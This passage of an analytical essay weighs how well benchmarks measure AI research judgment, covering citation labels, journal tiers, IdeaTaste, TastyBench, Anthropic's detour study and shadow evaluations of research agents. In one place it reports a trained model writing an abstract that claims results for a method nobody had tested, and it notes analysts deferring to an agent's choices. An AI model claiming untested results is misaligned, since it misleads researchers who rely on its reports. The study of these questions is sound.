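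The models may instead have learned what each journal tends to publish and used clues in the pitches to predict the tier, without assessing the ideas. Gong and colleagues say that they removed the methods, but both of their sample pitches name the study design, one an experiment and the other a three-wave survey. The pitches also keep the original papers' terminology. *Academy of Management Review*, a top-tier journal, publishes theory without new data, so a pitch that mentions no study probably belongs in the top tier. The only journal in the set devoted to corporate strategy is also top-tier. In the other fields, the lowest tier includes specialised journals and some that fit the field poorly, such as tourism journals listed under sociology.

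Models without fine-tuning score near chance, and Gong and colleagues argue that they would do better if surface clues were enough. But a model can't use a clue without knowing which tier it indicates, and the training labels supply that information. Some of their results favour the habits reading. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3% on the shorter pitches, so it depended heavily on details beyond the core question. Models trained on management pitches averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, as one would expect if it lacked facts about journals rather than time to think, though it seemed to help Claude Fable 5 on TASTE.

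The models may still be using real judgment. Standards differ between fields, and part of being a good management researcher is knowing which questions the field considers important. The crudest clues alone also can't easily explain GPT-4.1's results on short pitches and on pairs. A sharper test would compare pitches on the same topic with the same study design, or articles that one journal accepted with ones it rejected. Until someone runs it, there is strong evidence that models can learn to predict a journal's tier, but at most moderate evidence that they learned to recognise good ideas. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models may inherit a bias towards incremental research. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) also separates predicting where a paper will appear from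 judging its true quality.

Like outcome labels taken from published papers, the journal tiers depend on how well researchers carried out an idea, and they leave out ideas that researchers abandoned or no journal accepted. A model could therefore sort published work accurately and still fail to identify which of five untested ideas a researcher should drop.

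## Use citations and the later choices of a research community

A paper's citations depend on how the rest of the field later used it, rather than on the opinions of the few reviewers who decided whether to accept it. Citation counts are also free and cover millions of papers, so several teams have used them to test or train a model's research judgment. Another approach is to check whether a model's proposals resemble what researchers in the area later published.

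### What a citation count measures

A researcher may cite a paper because she used its method, because she wants to show that hers is better, or because everyone who writes on the topic cites it. A citation count therefore reflects a paper's visibility, the size of its topic and current fashion as well as its usefulness. Suppose two papers are equally useful, and each is cited by 5% of later papers on its topic. If one topic has 2,000 later papers and the other has 200, the counts are 100 and 10. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations don't measure uptake in industry and public policy.

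Citations also come late. Suppose a project takes six months to carry out and write up, and the evaluator then counts citations for 15 months. The score arrives 21 months after the model proposed the project. Given how fast Claude improved on Anthropic's training-code task, the model would by then be badly out of date and perhaps retired.

Evaluators avoid waiting for citations to accumulate by asking models about papers that are already a few years old. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, collected citation counts in March 2026 but used no paper published after December 2024, because very recent papers have low counts whatever their quality. But a model may remember which of the older papers became famous.

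### Whether reviewers' scores predict citations

Seven years after their experiment with two committees, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the NeurIPS 2014 papers. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the results. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two papers also has more citations, assuming bell curves.

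| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | More cited of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| Potential impact | accepted | 0.16 | 55% |
| Reviewer's own confidence | accepted | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality | rejected | 0.22 | 57% |

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

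They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of this contrast is probably statistical. NeurIPS accepted papers largely on their scores, so accepted papers have similar scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and citations. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three-quarters of papers would imply about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the shortfall is suggestive but could be chance. The reviewers did miss some large successes, including a rejected paper that has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

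The result doesn't show whether reviewer scores or citations are the worse proxy. NeurIPS asked reviewers to score impact separately from quality, so it may have wanted a quality score that ignores future citations. But the disagreement affects how models are tested. A model that copied the reviewers perfectly would pick the more cited of two accepted papers only 52% of the time, so a test that used citations as labels would make it seem to have no judgment.

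### Authors' rankings of their own papers

People who know the work well may do better. Su, Collina and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to the ICML 2023 conference to rank their own papers by quality just after the deadline (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025). They collected rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors, then counted 16 months of citations for the 1,527 papers they could match reliably.

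Authors' top-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were some author's first choice, though five were some author's last choice. Su and colleagues also split each author's papers by review score, and the table gives average citations for the higher and lower groups.

| | Accepted, higher | Accepted, lower | Rejected, higher | Rejected, lower |
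|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences for authors' own rankings are statistically significant, and Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than reviews do. For accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the same authors' other submissions. If that paper counts once among the 280 authors in this comparison, leaving it out shrinks the gap for self-rankings from 13.5 to about 10 and widens the gap for review scores from 8 to about 11, which puts the reviewers slightly ahead. For rejected papers, the advantage of self-rankings does not depend on that paper.

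The study still gives some reason to think that people can predict citations when they know enough. An author has seen every failed experiment and knows which result surprised her. She also knows which paper she plans to promote and which co-author is famous, and promotion and fame affect citations without making a paper better. A model that reads only an abstract has neither kind of knowledge. Su and colleagues found that the pattern held after adjusting for self-citations and for how early a preprint appeared. But the authors were ranking finished work, which is much easier than choosing a project.

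### Taste defined as expected citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, go further and define taste through citations. The potential impact of a paper p is

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c₁(p) is the number of citations the paper receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and E stands for the expected value. A model has good judgment if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the larger I. It is good at proposing research if its ideas have a large I on average. The sum may be infinite for some papers, but only the difference between two papers' running totals matters.

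This definition equates the quality of research with its citations instead of treating citations as a proxy for quality. In the example of the two equally useful papers, preferring the one on the larger topic therefore counts as better taste. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are imperfect feedback. In practice, they also have to replace the infinite sum with the citations a paper has received so far.

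The training set contains 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same narrow subfield and have similar dates, and the more cited one leads by at least 8 citations and at least 30% of its own count. In the 1,000 main test pairs, the lead is at least 32 citations and at least 50% of the more cited paper's count. A pair with 300 and 200 citations is therefore excluded from the test, because the lead is only a third of the higher count.

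They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing and predicts which has more citations. It answers each question eight times, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers.

Training raised the score of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, from 69.7% to 82.7% under the both-orders rule. GPT-5.4, which did not have this training, scored 81.6%. That gap is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be luck, and in computer science GPT-5.4 led by 87.5% to 83.5%. A very small model gained the most, rising from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its first score was far below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain comes from answering consistently in both orders.

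GPT-5.4's score is some evidence against the idea that models lack judgment until someone trains it. But Tong and colleagues compare their model only with other models, so the score can't show how their model or GPT-5.4 would perform against a researcher.

### What a model could use besides quality

Abstracts usually report results, so a model that reads "we improve accuracy by 12 points" is judging work that has already succeeded, and could do well by learning which kinds of claim attract citations. Gong and colleagues used research pitches that left out the results, which makes their task closer to choosing a project.

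Topic is another cue, even within a subfield, because papers can differ greatly in how many people work on their problem. Tong and colleagues controlled for topic with 245 pairs of papers that have similar wording, and for author with 541 pairs that each share an author. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so the gains are unlikely to come only from famous names or broad topics. However, two papers with similar abstracts may still belong to lines of work that differ in popularity.

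Memorization explains little of the gain, because training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, after the original model's release. Training also raised its accuracy at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the better review scores, to 88.5%. These pairs came from the best and worst tenth of submissions each year, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so the result is compatible with the near-zero correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers. Review scores and citations can both separate the best submissions from the worst and still rank good papers differently.

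Kale and colleagues object that the pairs are arbitrary papers, whereas researchers usually compare ideas for reaching the same goal. They extracted a goal and an idea, without results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and trained a model to predict which of five classes each paper fell into by citations per year. It chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. But each paper supplies only one goal and one idea, so the model may learn which goals are popular without learning which idea suits a goal best. Predicting the class from the goal alone would test this. If accuracy stayed near 48%, the idea would add little to the prediction.

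Tong and colleagues also used a citation judge to train a second model to propose research. Three language models preferred its ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. One sample abstract claims "We demonstrate that UG-VR achieves a dual improvement", though the trained model had just invented UG-VR and nobody had tested it. The untrained model's abstract makes similar claims, so the judges were comparing two sets of made-up results. Given how poorly reviewers' ratings held up in Si and colleagues' studies, the 81.5% is weak evidence of better ideas.

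### How fast citations arrive

*TastyBench* reached a far less favourable result with a related label. It used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, to reward work that quickly helps others in the field. It started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all published between January and March 2024 and cited at least 20 times. It kept 38 that proposed new training methods for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over the first 15 months.

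A language model summarised each paper's core idea in a paragraph that left out the results, and the tested models compared these paragraphs in pairs. The developers turned each model's choices into a ranking, and the model's taste score is the correlation between that ranking and the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all scored badly. Explicitly telling them to maximise citation velocity made no difference.

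To test whether a paragraph gave the models too little information, the developers replaced it with a summary of 300 to 400 words for the 25 papers with suitable full texts. This did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when given the whole introduction and methods section. Because introductions often discuss the results, the developers treat this score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste, and they conclude that the models don't have it.

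The developers rightly don't claim that the models are worse than people, since no people took the test. With 38 papers, even a model with no skill could score between about −0.3 and 0.3 by chance, so the test could easily miss a modest ability. The developers also suspect that velocity reflects access to computing power and the authors' prestige, and they found that it mostly tracks total citations. All 38 papers had succeeded, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid a project that fails.

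Scores of roughly 80% on one citation test and almost nothing on another may therefore be weak evidence of how good the models are. In Tong and colleagues' main test, the better paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and the abstracts can mention results. TastyBench compares papers that were all fairly successful, on one narrow topic, with the results removed. Its task is closer to a researcher's choice among several promising projects, but the test is small, so its result is much less certain.

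A commenter on TastyBench proposed a different test: summarise a subfield as of a model's training cutoff, have the model suggest about five research topics, and compare them with what researchers published in the following months. The developers found this interesting but saw an obvious weakness in treating the field's actual direction as the best one.

### Matching what a community did next

IdeaTaste, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, is a much larger version of that proposal. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, agents could search only papers published up to the end of 2025. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers published between January and August 2026.

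The citation score compares two documents by dividing the number of references they share by the number that appear in either. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30 and they share five, the similarity is 5/45, or 11%. It then pairs each proposal with the most similar human paper, and each human paper with the most similar proposal, so a population of proposals scores well only if it covers the area's literature and cites little outside it.

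For the idea score, a language model splits every document into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks, for each human paper, whether any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it on each part. Agreement on a part has weight −log₂(p), where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. In automated research, 38% match on motivation and 3% on research plan, so the weights are 1.4 and 5.1. Approach and plan together account for about 70% of the weight there, although human papers rarely match each other on them either.

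The human level is the average score when each 2026 paper is compared with all the others using the same calculation. For ideas it is 12.3%, so people also match one another on only a small part of the weighted total. Models reached about 18% of that level, a raw score of around 2%, and about 26% of the human level for reference lists.

### What the human authors knew

No person wrote proposals from the frozen literature, so calling this the "human level" wrongly suggests that people and models did the same task. An author who published in August 2026 could respond to papers and products from that spring. If a company releases a new kind of model in March and 50 research groups study its weaknesses, their papers will match one another well, and no agent limited to literature through 2025 could have predicted them. Papers from the same laboratory may also share problems, methods and many references.

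Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides had different information, but it is hard to say how much this matters. As a made-up example, if half of the idea matches between human papers came from such shared news, people working only from the 2025 literature would reach half the human level. The models, at 18% of the human level, would then achieve 36% of what those people did.

Group size also favours the humans. In machine learning systems, each human paper had 5,187 others it could match, while most model populations contained 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of size by enlarging two models' populations to match the human set. The models' scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so size explains only part of the gap.

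### Good ideas that nobody else had

The most obvious objection is that a good but unorthodox idea gets no credit, and even a fairly ordinary one can fail to match a human paper. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time, so fetching the right ones from memory causes delays. One human paper retrains the model to reuse experts it has recently loaded. One AI proposal predicts which experts the model will need and fetches them early. It matches the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach, and that mismatch doesn't show that the proposal would work less well.

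Zhong and colleagues reply with a blinded review, in which eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 of the human papers. Half of them had a match in the other group. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| | Overall rating | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a match | 39.2 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
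| Human papers with a match | 50.0 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Proposals without a match scored 26 points below human papers on expected success, while those with a match scored 15 points below. Zhong and colleagues therefore regard the unmatched proposals as weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

That reading is plausible for the average proposal, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by about one point, and their contribution scores hardly differ. If expected-success scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across documents (a guess), the 11-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. An average also can't rule out a few excellent ideas among many poor ones, and those few are what people usually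 hope for from unorthodox research.

The comparison with human papers also has problems. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of reviews of the proposals and 39% of reviews of the papers, so the blinding worked only partly. Researchers have normally tried an approach and dropped the versions that failed before they publish it, which should make the published approach look more likely to succeed. The reply also relies on experts' opinions of untried ideas. Zhong and colleagues consider such opinions unreliable and built IdeaTaste to avoid them.

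Their review also raises doubts about the matching score. The next table compares each model's idea score, averaged over the four areas, with the reviewers' overall rating. The idea scores come from the setting where agents received a topic and could see one another's work.

| Model | Idea matching | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
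| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

The more often a model's ideas matched human ones, the lower reviewers rated its proposals, with one small exception. Each rating covers only 16 proposals, so the exact order is uncertain, but the small sample probably doesn't explain why Llama 4 Scout is at opposite ends of the two rankings. Zhong and colleagues note this case and conclude that matching does not increase with capability. Perhaps vague proposals match more easily, because a general statement of a problem fits many papers. Either the matching score or the reviewers' ratings must be a bad way to rank these models. IdeaTaste may still be right that models' choices differ from people's, but it is a poor guide to which model has the best judgment.

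### Popularity, speed and conformity

Two hypothetical projects show how the measures can conflict. Project A, a quick improvement to a popular training method, gets 40 citations in its first year and half as many each year after that. Project B, a measuring tool for a neglected problem, gets five citations in its first year and five more each year than the year before.

| | Project A | Project B |
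|---|---|---|
| Citations after 15 months | 45 | about 8 |
| Citations after seven years | 79 | 140 |

TastyBench would favour A, while a citation count after seven years, like Cortes and Lawrence's, would favour B. Tong and colleagues' formal definition would also favour B if its citations keep growing, because A's can never pass 80. But their test on papers from 2025 uses citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to 19 months old, so it would favour A. IdeaTaste doesn't use citations of the new work. A would match well if several other groups had the same idea that year, but B would match poorly if its author was the only person to take up the problem, even if everyone later used her tool.

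A model trained on any of these labels would learn that label's bias. Training on citations would favour crowded topics, and training on velocity would favour work that others can use immediately. Training on matches would encourage the model to propose what other researchers were about to do anyway, which is of little use to a research group.

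## Score decisions inside real research sessions

Researchers make many of their judgment calls in the middle of a project, when a run has crashed or a result looks odd. Logs of their sessions record these calls and what happened next, so an evaluator can test a model on real decisions without inventing proposals or waiting for citations. But a log shows the consequences only of the choice the researcher made.

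### Anthropic's study of detours

Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments where the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

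Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic chose the moments behind the 51% figure because the researcher had gone wrong, and says that the comparison is not like-for-like, so the figure does not show parity with researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* makes it easy to misread that way by describing the moments as difficult junctures and reporting that Claude "matched the human's judgment 51% of the time".

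Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and the quality of their suggestions varies randomly and independently. Over all decisions, each wins half the time. If an evaluator keeps only the half of the decisions where the researcher's suggestions were worst, the model wins 75% of them, compared with 25% of the rest.

Mythos Preview's 64% is below the first of these figures, and the models' 20% is below the second, so by this simple calculation the researchers were better. But real suggestions are not independent, because researchers and models can misread the same confusing log. This dependence would pull both figures towards 50%, which could explain the 64% but would make the 20% look worse for the models.

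### How many decisions would have to be detours

Suppose every decision resembles either the detours or the strong moves, and let d be the share that resembles the detours. Mythos Preview then wins more than half of all decisions if

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) > 0.50

which gives d > 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68%. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 97%.

Anthropic does not say what share of its researchers' decisions are detours, but a researcher who took a detour at two out of three decisions would rarely finish anything. If the true share were 10%, Mythos Preview would win about 24% of decisions.

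The break-even share depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even share of detours |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Mythos Preview's true rate on detours is 56% | 83% |
| Mythos Preview's true rate on detours is 72% | 58% |
| 30% of the strong moments were ties, each worth half a win | 52% |
| A decision at a detour matters three times as much | 42% |

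The rates of 56% and 72% are roughly the ends of the 95% confidence interval for 129 moments. The last two rows use invented values.

Ties matter because a model can match a very strong move but can't beat it. A model with perfect judgment might often suggest exactly what the researcher did. If the judge then had to pick a winner, or Anthropic counted a tie as a failure to win, the model would get no credit for being right. Anthropic does not explain how it handled ties, so the 20% may make the models look worse than they are.

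Stakes matter because a detour can waste a day, while a slightly worse choice at a routine moment may waste a few minutes. In the last row, Mythos Preview's lead on detours is 64 − 36 = 28 points, and its deficit on strong moves is 80 − 20 = 60. Weighting detours three times as heavily raises the lead to 84 and lowers the break-even share to 60 / (84 + 60), or 42%.

The calculation also assumes that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gives that figure for the models in general. Most real decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong. If a model won exactly half of these ordinary decisions, they would not affect who comes out ahead, and the 68% would apply to the rest. Nobody has measured how often a model wins them. The sample also leaves out sessions that never got back on track, where better advice might have helped most.

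### A judge who knows the ending

A sensible decision can turn out badly. Suppose a training run crashes, and the researcher checks the data-loading code first because it caused the last three crashes. This time the cause is a faulty chip, so she loses an afternoon. A model that suggests checking the chip looks wiser to a judge who knows the cause, even if nothing in the log pointed to the chip.

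The judge sees what the researcher's step led to, including every dead end, but has to imagine the results of the model's step because nobody carried it out. This hindsight probably helps the models on the detours and the researchers on the strong moves, where the judge knows that the researchers' steps worked. It may therefore have raised the 64% and lowered the 20%.

A judge who knows how the session ended also has an advantage over a panel rating untried proposals, because the judge knows what was causing the crash. A fair comparison requires carrying out both suggestions from the same starting point, which is practical for a short debugging session but much less practical for a month of research.

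The judge also comes from the same family as the models it scores, so it may prefer Claude's way of writing or share its blind spots. The result on strong moves rules out a judge that simply favours Claude, and gives a rough limit on a milder bias. If the judge wrongly gives the model a fixed share of the decisions the researcher should have won, that share can be at most 20%, the level at which bias alone would explain every model win on the strong moves. Correcting for a bias of that size lowers Mythos Preview's win rate on the detours from 64% to (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 55%.

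The bias could be larger on the detours, though, because a preference for one style matters more when the two suggestions are close in quality. Anthropic does not report how often human experts agree with the judge. Even experts may not have provided a clear standard, since Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with the study's carefully filtered labels 77% of the time.

### Whose decision was it?

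The researchers in these sessions were already working with Claude, so Claude may have suggested some of the "human" choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent when choosing between two options, they would have matched it about half the time.

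Anthropic's researchers may defer less than those analysts. But if they deferred at all, the detour study partly compares new models with a person and an older Claude working together. A detour that Claude proposed and the researcher accepted would count as the researcher's error.

People can also give the model too much credit. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, describes early claims by staff that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

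Deference complicates another of Anthropic's measures. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. Better judgment would raise that rate, but so would better execution or users accepting more of what the agent proposes.

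### The improvement between models

The rise from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for Mythos Preview is better evidence than either figure alone. Every model was scored on the same 129 moments against the same human choices, so the selection of detours can't explain the difference. Hindsight can't explain it either, unless it favours the newer model's suggestions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell in between, at 55% and 59%.

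The 13-point rise would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points if the two models had faced separate sets of moments. They faced the same moments, so the real margin is probably smaller, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Some of the gain could still come from newer models being more willing to contradict the researcher. That would raise their scores on detours without any improvement in judgment. A model that always told the researcher to stop and question her approach would do well on detours and badly on strong moves. If separate results for each model showed a rise on the detours with no fall on the strong moves, that would be good evidence that judgment had improved.

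Even then, the improvement would apply only to choosing the next step on a problem that someone else had picked. Anthropic calls this an early signal and argues that day-to-day research is largely a series of such decisions. But a model can make most of those decisions well and still fail if it can't tell that the whole approach needs to change.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whole projects with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, then had the original authors review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer or find it online, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

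One question was whether researchers can describe a chatbot's personality as a point in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer and delegate work to copies of itself. Each had $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments, and access to the open web. Kirgis and colleagues set a deadline of five days and extended it by one. They also fixed a software bug and asked the agents to make their papers more readable, but gave no hints about the research.

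The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in their scores.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so the apparent control over the trait might have been circular. He also objected to the small, hand-written training sets.

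In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that those particular signals don't work, so the experimental result was correct, but the agent had concluded far too much from it. He also found that the alarm the agent recommended instead largely copied earlier methods.

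### Which failures were failures of judgment

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from the software bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and assembled complete papers. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

The agents also began well, with first hypotheses that both reviewers found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They did worse when early results disappointed. The alarm agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction again. The personality agent had planned to compare three methods but settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked promising.

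Kirgis and colleagues list five types of failure, which mix judgment with execution. The table sorts the main examples by whether someone had already set the goal and the test for success.

| What the agents did | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then dropped them | judgment |
| Answered criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project | judgment |
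| Claimed that no signal could work after trying a few | judgment |
| Exceeded the nine-page limit | execution |
| Left a paid-for review unused (one run) | execution |
| Wrote papers that experts struggled to follow | mostly execution |
| Cut exploration short despite instructions | both |
| Left more than half of the model budget unspent | unclear |

Fixing the execution failures probably wouldn't have saved either paper. A shorter, clearer version of the alarm paper would still have made the same unjustified claim. The reviewers' most serious objections were to the choice of data and experiments and to the conclusions drawn from them, so these cases support the view that judgment held the agents back more than execution did.

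But the standards for the two skills were very different. The engineering passed if the experiments ran and the results were reproducible, while the research had to be good enough for a top conference. Nobody asked an expert engineer whether the code was good enough to build on, although Kirgis and colleagues describe the files as a sprawling set of folders. A stricter review might have made the engineering look weaker, as with patches that pass their tests.

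Some apparent failures of judgment may also have been failures of memory. The agents lost track of instructions during the run, and an agent that has forgotten why it dropped an idea is less able to return to it. The software bug wiped the alarm agent's working memory 14 times and the personality agent's five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug mattered much, since the two papers had similar faults. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had just stuck to an early conclusion.

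The agents had access to better judgment than they used. In a separate step, a copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper itself, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' objections, including that six failed signals do not prove that none can work. The agents gave these objections about the same weight as minor complaints. Models may learn to recognise bad research before they learn to repair it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

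### A second model, and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, in case OpenClaw had limited the first agent. The new agent used real data that had changed over time, while the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise, it made many of the same mistakes, including running experiments that were too small and contributing nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

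This makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures. It doesn't separate the model's effect from the software's, as a reader commented on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). Keeping track of time and deciding when to call in a reviewer depend on both. More reasoning certainly helped, since pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off produced much worse papers.

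Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the study, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate and the two projects were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. Even with a 75% success rate, both would fail about 6% of the time. The low scores and detailed logs are more informative than the number of rejections because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance, and why.

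There was also no human baseline, because nobody gave another researcher the same question, budget and six days. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. NeurIPS committees reject roughly three-quarters of submissions, most of them written by people, so rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. Scores of 1 and 2 from confident experts are stronger evidence, but those experts had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and added that he wouldn't say so in a real review.

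Both reviewers are also co-authors of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of its leaders, acknowledge that people know them for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. They call the findings tentative, have published the reviews in full and plan to test more papers. *Open-World Evaluations*, an earlier paper from the same project, argues that small, detailed studies like this one can complement benchmarks, which can overstate and understate what AI systems do in practice. Kirgis and colleagues' results show that two recent models could do the engineering for a research project and still run it badly, but not how common this is or whether newer models have the same problem.

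Neither Anthropic's study nor the shadow evaluations asked a model to choose the research question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) looked at that choice in political economy. They report that the latest models outdo a prominent political scientist's published papers in study design, but usually not in the choice of question. A model could fall short of that very demanding standard and still choose questions better than most researchers do.

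## Separate a scoring effect from a training effect

The strongest reply to the measurability objection is that developers train models with the same quick checks that evaluators use to score them, so models may really be worse at skills that are hard to score. This reply is hard to dismiss because it is compatible with everything in the objection about scoring.

### How a cheap check trains a skill

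*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training in which a program checks the model's output and computes the reward directly. For code, the program usually runs tests.

1. The developer gives the model a programming task.
2. The model attempts it eight times.
3. A program runs the tests. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25.
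4. The training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely, because they beat the average by 0.75, and those in the failing attempts less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

Step 3 is the obstacle for research judgment. With 1,000 tasks, the developer has 8,000 attempts to score. If the tests take ten seconds per attempt, one computer can score them all in 22 hours. Experts spending ten minutes on each research proposal, as in TASTE, would need 1,333 hours. Carrying out the proposals, at 100 hours each as in Si and colleagues' second study, would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

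Developers can use a substitute judge, such as a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score any answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) objects that such judges add bias and limit the trained model to the judge's competence. If a judge errs at random and picks the better of two proposals 87% of the time, the better one still earns 0.74 more reward on average, so training is slower but goes in the right direction. A preference that the judge shares with the experts who trained it does more harm, because training would strengthen it.

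In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far training on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The table gives the share of maths problems solved and the win rate in open-ended conversation.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
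|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths prompts, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
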